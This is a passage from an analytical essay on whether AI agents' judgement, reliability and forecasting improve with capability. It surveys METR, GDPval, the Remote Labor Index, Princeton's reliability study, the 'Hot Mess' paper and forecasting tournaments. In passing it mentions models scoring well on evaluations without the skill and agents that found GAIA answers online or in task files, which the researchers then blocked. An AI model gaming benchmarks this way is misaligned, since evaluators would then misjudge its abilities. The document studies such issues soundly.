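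Models were weaker on costlier tasks. An earlier METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, suggests one reason. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR then estimated what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the AI for the same money. The AI is the cheaper option only below that budget.

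The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 percent. The cost of human work in this comparison is very uncertain, because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. These sources suggest people need roughly 16 hours for each 1 percent speed-up, most of them spent on ideas that fail.

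Success in this experiment was measured by time, so the agents' weakness can't be due to an unclear goal. More likely, they were poor at choosing which ideas deserved an expensive trial. The project's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the AI ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. Choosing what to try next takes judgement even when the final result is easy to measure.

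The November update also included direct tests of judgement. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designers have to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a model might score well without having the skill, which they learn largely from experience. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

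These findings are compatible if METR's bar marks a design as worth considering and a useful evaluation has to clear a higher one. On that reading, the best designs are now nearly worth considering, but METR's researchers still would not use any of them. An organisation that would use none of a system's proposals cannot safely let it choose evaluations by itself. The move from clearly below the bar to borderline does show that capability has improved, and it comes from comparing models from different years, which most evidence about judgement does not do.

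The pace of that improvement is hard to compare with the pace of progress on coding. METR can express progress on coding in hours of work, but there is no obvious way to turn two verbal grades into a rate. A model that started just below the bar might also cross it through small gains. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify.

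The other exercise, scoring philosophical arguments, is closer to the nuance of a decision about a dying patient's treatment, because competent philosophers disagree. That disagreement also makes it harder to interpret the finding that models did worse than people. Researchers need a standard to rank anyone's scoring, and if that standard is other people's ratings, a model could rank low for holding an unusual view as well as for judging poorly. Overlooking a contradiction is a mistake, but giving a controversial premise more weight than the panel does may not be.

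Designing an evaluation depends heavily on tacit knowledge, but the people who use it largely agree on its purpose. Scoring a philosophical argument involves more disagreement, but the score has no consequences for anyone. Neither exercise required a model to choose between people's interests. The weaker results are good evidence that a model skilled at coding is not equally skilled at everything else, but only indirect evidence about decisions in a hospital or a court.

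### Faster progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks

Two weeks before the update, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

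The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The case for acceleration also depends on models that the public cannot test. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential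 RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos.

METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and the pace of progress has only doubled, which is a good reason not to treat self-reported productivity as a measure of results.

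Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A disputed estimate that nobody outside can reproduce deserves less weight than METR's public time-horizon data, although the secrecy does not make the estimate wrong and METR was able to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

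Judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold still leaves much room for interpretation. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

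These results are for well-specified tasks, so they offer limited evidence about nuanced decisions. A task is well specified when the person setting it has stated what would count as success. Suppose an insurer asks an agent to check 400 claims against the wording of a policy. The job is long, but each answer follows from a document. If the wording excludes one claim because a bereaved customer posted a form two days late, the insurer may still have to decide whether to pay it. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what would count as success, which involves asking what the rule was for and what the company owes her. Two experienced claims managers may answer those questions differently.

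METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists the index's focus on verifiable tasks as one reason the acceleration might be overestimated. METR says it is even less certain about broader, less precisely defined tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reached a similar conclusion from public data. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, where models worked without external tools, but there was too little early data to be sure.

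The Anthropic study also found that people were still directing the work. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance and much less from fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. A company can therefore make faster progress with AI while its own researchers still make most of the decisions that need judgement.

### Two benchmarks of professional work

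OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well models do paid professional work. It released the benchmark in September 2025 with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on real work. A model might have to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan using files supplied with the task.

A human expert from the same occupation grades the model's work by comparing it with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and picking the better one or calling a tie. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

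AI systems look much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken a person about 29 hours on average, although half took less than 12. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as a finished commission.

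The best agent at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of projects (six of 240). Claude Opus 4.5 later raised the best score to 3.75 percent (nine projects). That model came out in November 2025, so its result is weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

When each test was new, GPT-5 won or tied 38.8 percent of comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index projects were longer than the GDPval tasks, and many required video, three-dimensional models or other files that language models handle badly. Agents often delivered incomplete work or files that would not open. These failures show that a system could not do the job, but not that it lacked judgement. Better tools might prevent many of them without improving the model's judgement.

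GDPval's high scores are no better evidence of judgement, because the person who wrote each task had already decided what the client needed, which documents were relevant and what form the answer should take. A lawyer who receives a brief from the model still has to decide whether the client should sue. Like most test scores, GDPval's also don't reflect how serious an error is, so a care plan that loses because of a dangerous dose counts the same as one that loses because of a clumsy layout.

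In OpenAI's GDPval, experts who graded the same comparison agreed about 71 percent of the time. A grader's preference is therefore partly a matter of taste, and small differences between the best models may reflect which experts graded them. A score of 100 percent on work that calls for judgement would be suspicious, because it would mean that every expert preferred the model's style or saw no difference.

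### What a rising score says about decisions

METR's tasks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all draw on real work, but not at random. METR needs tasks that a program can mark. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index need work that one worker can complete from a written request and that graders can judge from the result. This leaves out decisions that require someone to find out what is wrong, persuade a colleague or return to the question next month when the facts have changed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical grading favours clear-cut tasks, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports success rates on researchers' everyday work that are lower than benchmark trends would suggest.

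METR's tasks also lack the stakes of real ones, because an agent can usually recover from a mistake easily. In a list of differences that Witkin quotes, METR says that very few of its tasks are "punishing", few make an agent ration a limited resource, and none involves other autonomous agents.

The time a task takes a person also reflects its complexity much better than its nuance. Renaming 5,000 files by hand takes days but requires no judgement. A nurse may have less than a minute to decide whether a frightened patient who says she is fine means it. On METR's scale, the renaming is by far the harder task. A model that moved from one-minute tasks to three-day tasks might be no better at understanding the patient.

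These limits get worse over time because researchers replace benchmarks with harder ones once models saturate them, and the easiest way to make a gradable task harder is to make it longer. Benchmark tasks therefore keep getting more complex but require about as much nuance as before. A reader who sees only the rising trend line could easily mistake it for progress on both complexity and nuance.

Blind reviews could show how models' judgement is changing if one panel of experts graded several generations of models and several practitioners on the same hard cases in a single sitting. Grading everything together would keep the panel's standards from drifting between models. The practitioners' pass rate would show how much agreement with the panel to expect. The method is slow and expensive, and it would produce perhaps a few hundred graded decisions, whereas METR's programs can mark thousands,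 so even a real improvement between generations might be too small to detect.

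## Repeated-run tests: does reliability rise with capability?

An average score does not show whether an agent that succeeds today would succeed again tomorrow. If an agent handles a refund request correctly 90 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it handles the same request correctly eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts at a task pass^k. Pass@k is the chance of succeeding in at least one of them. An agent that succeeds half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6 percent and a pass^8 of 0.4 percent.

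Pass@k suits work where someone can easily check every attempt and keep a good one, such as writing code that has tests. For delegated decisions, pass^k is a better measure because each decision takes effect, with no chance to pick the best of eight attempts.

The 43 percent is also the lowest pass^8 possible with a 90 percent average. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90 percent. Only repeated runs can distinguish this agent from one that fails at random.

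### The Princeton study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran such tests on agents built from 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The Princeton University team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings or issues refunds for a simulated airline customer under a written policy, and a program checks whether the airline's database ends up as it should. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

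Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where developers allowed it, the team switched off the deliberate randomness in the model's output, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. The agents also attempted the tasks with instructions reworded as a hurried customer might write them, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the team injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the agents' tool calls, or changed date formats and the names of database fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how much harm that could do.

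The researchers group their measurements into four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people.

| Dimension | What it covers | Results across model generations |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives rewording, tool failures and format changes | Most models already coped with failures and format changes, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely |
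| Predictability | Whether confidence matches results (calibration) and separates successes from failures (discrimination) | Calibration improved clearly; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that could do | Far fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds still the most common |

The overall reliability score averages the first three. Safety is kept separate because an average would hide an agent that causes a disaster once in a hundred runs. Over the two years, accuracy rose on both benchmarks, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of possible actions makes consistent behaviour easier, though they acknowledge that other differences between the benchmarks could explain the gap. If they are right, the result is discouraging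 for nuanced decisions, which rarely limit an agent to a few possible actions.

### How consistent the agents were

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs on task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent. The researchers wanted a measure of how repeatable an agent is, separate from how good it is.

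On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.55 means that two runs of the same task end differently about 28 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent at 0.87.

The leaderboard gives a somewhat more favourable picture than the study's summary. The four most accurate agents, which succeed on 75 to 80 percent of attempts, have consistency scores of 0.81 to 0.87. Eight agents with accuracies between 44 and 71 percent score only 0.55 to 0.73. The least accurate agent, at 17 percent, scores 0.80 because it consistently fails most tasks. Among agents that can do a fair share of the tasks, the most accurate are also the most consistent. This is compatible with the study's finding of little improvement, because the researchers compared successive models on each benchmark, and newer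 models did not reliably beat older ones on both.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Agents generally took similar kinds of action across runs, but in a different order. A different order is harmless if the result is the same, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

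### Why escalation depends on discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if it is right 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. To measure discrimination, the researchers paired each success with each failure and counted how often the agent was more confident in the success. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

Escalating decisions based on an agent's confidence can only work if the agent discriminates, meaning that it tends to be less confident in the decisions it gets wrong. Suppose an insurer's agent decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, and the staff have time to review 200. If the agent reports 90 percent confidence on every claim, it is perfectly calibrated, but the staff have no way to choose which claims to review. A random 200 would contain about 20 of the errors, leaving 80 among the other 800 claims, an error rate of 10 percent. If 60 of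 the errors were instead among the 200 claims on which the agent was least confident, reviewing those would leave 40 errors among the other 800, an error rate of 5 percent.

The improvement in calibration is therefore less useful than it sounds, and some of it may follow from higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 90 percent confidence is off by 60 percentage points when it is right 30 percent of the time, but by only 10 points when it is right 80 percent of the time, even though it is no better at telling which cases it gets wrong. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard, at 80 percent, scores 0.80 for calibration but 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than guessing. The best discrimination score is 0.75.

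The researchers also checked how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers an agent was most confident about. On τ-bench, accuracy hardly rose for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their own successes. On GAIA, most models could do this to some extent, but newer models were generally no better at it than older ones, and some were worse.

These results are for confidence that the agent reports about itself, which is all that most customers of a commercial model can obtain. An institution with thousands of past decisions might do better by training a separate program to predict the agent's errors. It could also run each case several times and escalate the cases where the runs disagree. Either method could miss nuanced cases, because an agent could be confident and consistent on a question about which competent people disagree.

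### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can learn to avoid, while the other fails on different tasks in every run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would need no separate attention if capability rose to perfect accuracy, because an agent that is always right is also always consistent and can safely report complete confidence. They consider this irrelevant in practice, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

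This is a good reason to measure reliability today, but it does not show that reliability will stay low as accuracy rises. Under the consistency formula, an agent with average accuracy a must score at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent. High enough accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency. It does not guarantee good discrimination, because an agent that errs once in a hundred decisions may still be unable to tell which one it got wrong. If accuracy keeps rising, inconsistency will probably stop being a serious problem well before institutions can tell which decisions contain the remaining errors.

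How much this matters depends on how rare the errors become. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study, says reliability would stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work once accuracy reached 99.9 to 99.999 percent. They doubt that agents are on course to get there. They admit that if the trend in their reliability score continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect going from 90 to 99 percent reliability to be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. Progress could still be steady if the steps are equally hard, as in Ord's half-life model, where each such step takes about a year.

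The study is too narrow to settle whether reliability rises with capability. It covers two benchmarks, with one version of the surrounding agent software for each. It uses only 26 τ-bench tasks, so one extra failure changes a run's accuracy by almost four percentage points. The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgement. The researchers warn that switching off the models' randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Both benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, so the results provide little evidence about nuanced decisions.

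The project's older figures may be unreliable. The blog post gives outcome consistency scores of 30 to 75 percent, but the team later found a mistake in the formula. It had given a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so a task that an agent completed four times out of five scored the same as one it completed about half the time. The team also discovered that agents could sometimes find GAIA's answers online or in a file that came with the task, and blocked access to those answers before producing the final results.

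In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all at least six months old. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. There were no results for later models, so the project can't show whether the latest gains in capability have changed the pattern.

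### Do errors become more random as tasks get longer?

Random errors and systematic errors need different remedies. If an insurer's agent rejects a valid claim in one run out of five, repeating the decision and taking the majority answer will usually correct it. If the agent rejects the claim every time because it misreads a clause, repetition won't help, but an auditor who discovers the misreading can find the other affected claims by checking those that involve the same clause.

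Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has bias but no variance. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when all the error is systematic, to 1, when all of it is random.

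The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was random. Questions that take more reasoning tend to be harder, so they also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Random error made up a larger share of the total in the longer attempts, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

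As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less random on easy questions. But on the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or rose, though the researchers call that trend noisy.

Random error (variance) can fall even as its share of total error rises. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.20, of which 0.05 is variance, and a large one has a total error of 0.08, of which 0.04 is variance. The random share doubles from 25 to 50 percent, yet the large model is both more accurate and less erratic. RobertM makes this objection with more extreme numbers in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He adds that in most of the experiments the random share held steady or fell as models grew, including in four of five groups of questions with Google's Gemma 3 models. A reply on the researchers' behalf conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion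 and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligent systems.

RobertM does not dispute the finding about length, but *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions what it means. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one, so the extra scatter might come from the questions rather than the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. The link between length and scatter therefore looks sound for these models and tasks, but its cause is unknown. Length is also a poor warning sign, because the longer attempts were no more likely to be wrong.

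The Princeton team found no such pattern on GAIA's harder questions, where some agents became more consistent and others less. The two studies measure different things. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question is perfectly consistent by the Princeton formula, because it fails every time, but its error is largely random by Hägele and colleagues' measure.

The most useful result for delegation in *The Hot Mess of AI* is that combining several of o4-mini's answers to a question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. The researchers note that this is impractical for actions in the world, which an agent usually can't reset and try again. An institution could still repeat the reasoning before acting. If an agent decides a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 percent of independent runs, the majority of five runs is right 94 percent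 of the time.

### Repeated runs of professional decisions

Several studies from 2026 had models repeat decisions closer to professional work. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide twice which of 1,131 research records to keep for a literature review. The two runs found 261 and 262 of the 316 records that belonged in the review. Although these totals were nearly identical, the runs disagreed on 94 records, including 29 of the 316 that belonged.

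Together, the two runs found 276 of the 316, and both missed the other 40. Each run caught about a quarter of the records the other missed. Two runs are too few to separate random from systematic errors properly, but repetition would clearly not have fixed most of the mistakes here.

Legal tasks show both kinds of failure, inconsistent answers and consistently wrong ones. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a language model to list the legal issues in court judgments. Two runs with the model's randomness switched off produced 78 and 83 issues, of which 63 matched. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on reading contracts. In one reported set of results, the answer was the same in all three runs on 24 of 30 questions, but wrong on three of those 24. In another, it was the same on 25 questions and wrong on four of them. A law firm that escalated only the contracts on which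 runs disagreed would miss those errors.

Researchers can test consistency even on questions of value, which have no answer key. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations, ten times in each condition. Depending on the question, the typical configuration gave its most common answer 63 to 84 percent of the time. The researchers call this quite uniform and compare it with a chance level of 20 percent on a five-point scale. That baseline is too low, because the most common answer among ten random picks from five options would account for about 38 percent of the picks on average. Some of the variation may be trivial, though, such as a move from "agree" to "strongly agree".

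Even so, if a hospital let such a model decide how much a patient's own behaviour should count against them, the answer could change from run to run. Doctors also judge similar cases differently on different days, so the model might still be more consistent than they are. To find out, researchers would have to give doctors the same cases more than once. Repeating the test with newer models would show whether consistency improves with capability. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which ran clinical agents repeatedly, concludes that a single run shows whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent.

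## Predictions scored against what happened

Repeated runs show whether a system decides consistently, but not whether it decides well. Many decisions that call for judgement depend partly on predictions that can later be checked against what happened. A judge setting bail has to estimate whether the defendant will appear at trial, a bank whether a borrower will repay, and a finance minister whether a new tax will drive companies abroad. Experienced people disagree about such predictions because the evidence is incomplete and often points both ways. A model forecasting these outcomes can't have memorised them in training, because they haven't happened yet.

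Forecasters usually give a probability, so a single forecast is seldom simply right or wrong. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950:

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of yes-or-no questions, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes" on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a defendant a 70 percent chance of appearing at trial. If the defendant appears, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If not, it is 0.7², or 0.49. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

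If 70 percent of such defendants appear, a forecaster who says 70 percent every time will average 0.21. One who exaggerates and says 90 percent will average 0.25, no better than one who says 50 percent. To average below 0.21, a forecaster must know something that helps distinguish the defendants who will appear from those who won't.

### Models against superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test of AI on world events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. It compares language models with the general public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters are a demanding standard because, in 2015 research cited by Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence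 now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away.

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives them a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101. A forecaster would get those scores by always giving the correct outcome a probability of about 72 percent and about 68 percent, respectively. Language models had already overtaken the public, whose median forecast had ranked second a year earlier.

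Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was about 15 percent, which is also compatible with equal accuracy but makes a real human lead more plausible.

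The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date, because the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with current models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute also admits that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Superforecasters might also do better today, since many forecasters now use AI for research.

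ForecastBench has dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions. The Institute considers these the better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events. But entrants receive the current market price along with each question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 forecasters, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had beaten that price once he allowed for the number of tests. A high score on market questions may therefore mostly show that a forecaster judged well when to keep the market price.

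### The Metaculus tournaments

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth. The Cup is a seasonal competition on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with hundreds of entrants. Questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the outcome and the longer they stayed close. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

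The win is limited evidence that AI now forecasts better than people, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to stringent head-to-head competitions. It was written while the Cup was under way, when AIs held five of the top ten places.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots don't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and scores the teams against each other. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores for six seasons, where zero means the teams did equally well.

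| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement for four seasons, then nearly caught up with the professionals. Metaculus cautions that the spring result, based on 99 questions, does not prove a tie, since its 95 percent interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. Some professionals still beat every individual bot, nine of the ten in spring and four in summer.

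These results are good evidence for the capability claim, and they cover questions that people used to answer largely by judgement. Telling the Future's author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, still thinks that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's. But he now believes forecasting requires less judgement than he had supposed, because people often use it in place of research they have no time to do. Preseen's agent, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. If he is right, AI has caught up partly by turning a nuanced task into a complex one through research. The same approach could work for other decisions, provided someone has written down the relevant facts.

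Forecasts from AI are also far cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that customers of another company, Mantic, already use its forecasts when making trading decisions, and that Mantic has worked for the British government. These cases are weak evidence for the delegation claim because the AI mostly advises.

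### Why individual lives are harder to predict

Forecasts about particular people have a much poorer record. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a child born around 2000. The outcomes included eviction, job loss and the child's grades at 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables per family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld from the teams.

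Predictions were scored by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best models explained at most about a fifth of the variance. For grades, the best R² was 0.19, so the typical error was only about 10 percent smaller than it would have been from predicting the average grade for every child. Across the six outcomes, the best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. Prediction errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so a more sophisticated method usually failed on the same families as a simpler one.

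The eviction question also shows why Brier scores from different tests are not comparable. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives an eviction rate of 6 percent in the training data. At that rate, predicting a 6 percent chance for every family yields a Brier score of 0.056. That is lower than the superforecasters' 0.081, but the forecast is useless for deciding which families to help because it gives them all the same chance.

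Lundberg, one of the Challenge's organisers, later looked for the causes of the errors. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

Y is the outcome, X is everything the data record about a person, and f(X) is the prediction. Children with identical records will still have different grades, and the average spread within groups of such children is the first term, the irreducible error. No method can remove it without different data, because nothing in the records distinguishes these children. The second term, the learning error, is the distance between the prediction and the group's true average. A better method or more training cases can reduce it.

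The researchers interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. Events in the six years between the last data collection and the grades caused some of the errors. One girl's father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy called Charles took his online classes in the basement for a term and played video games. He averaged 1.75 on a four-point scale, while the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

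The survey missed other causes that already existed when it took place. A girl called Lola got to school during a chaotic period because an elderly neighbour got her ready every morning, and no question covered that. Another girl, Hennessey, said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but her answer didn't show that her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police.

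The interviews show how predictions go wrong, but not how much of the total error each cause accounts for. People can also find a convincing reason for almost any outcome once they know it. To reduce this risk, the researchers kept the lead interviewer unaware of each child's predicted and actual grades.

Later attempts have had mixed results. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best of several machine-learning models predicted people's age at death from social and demographic data with an R² of just 0.013. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82, so it could barely distinguish people who died young from people who lived to be very old. *Large language models predict cognition and education* had better results, using essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. An essay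 can contain details that a form leaves out, but it is also a direct sample of the writer's thinking, so it should be much more informative about cognition than about a future eviction.

AI can therefore match the best human forecasters and still be wrong about most individuals by a wide margin. The tournaments compare AI with people, who face the same uncertainty, over days or months, while the Challenge compared its predictions with what actually happened six years later. An institution choosing between an AI and a human forecaster needs to know how they compare with each other, but it also needs to know how their predictions compare with outcomes to decide whether either is accurate enough to act on.

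### From a good prediction to a good decision

Bail is the best-known case for letting predictions guide decisions about individuals. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) that replacing judges with a machine-learning model could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 40 percent without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. As in Meehl's comparisons, the model only has to do better than the people who decide now, even if it is not very accurate.

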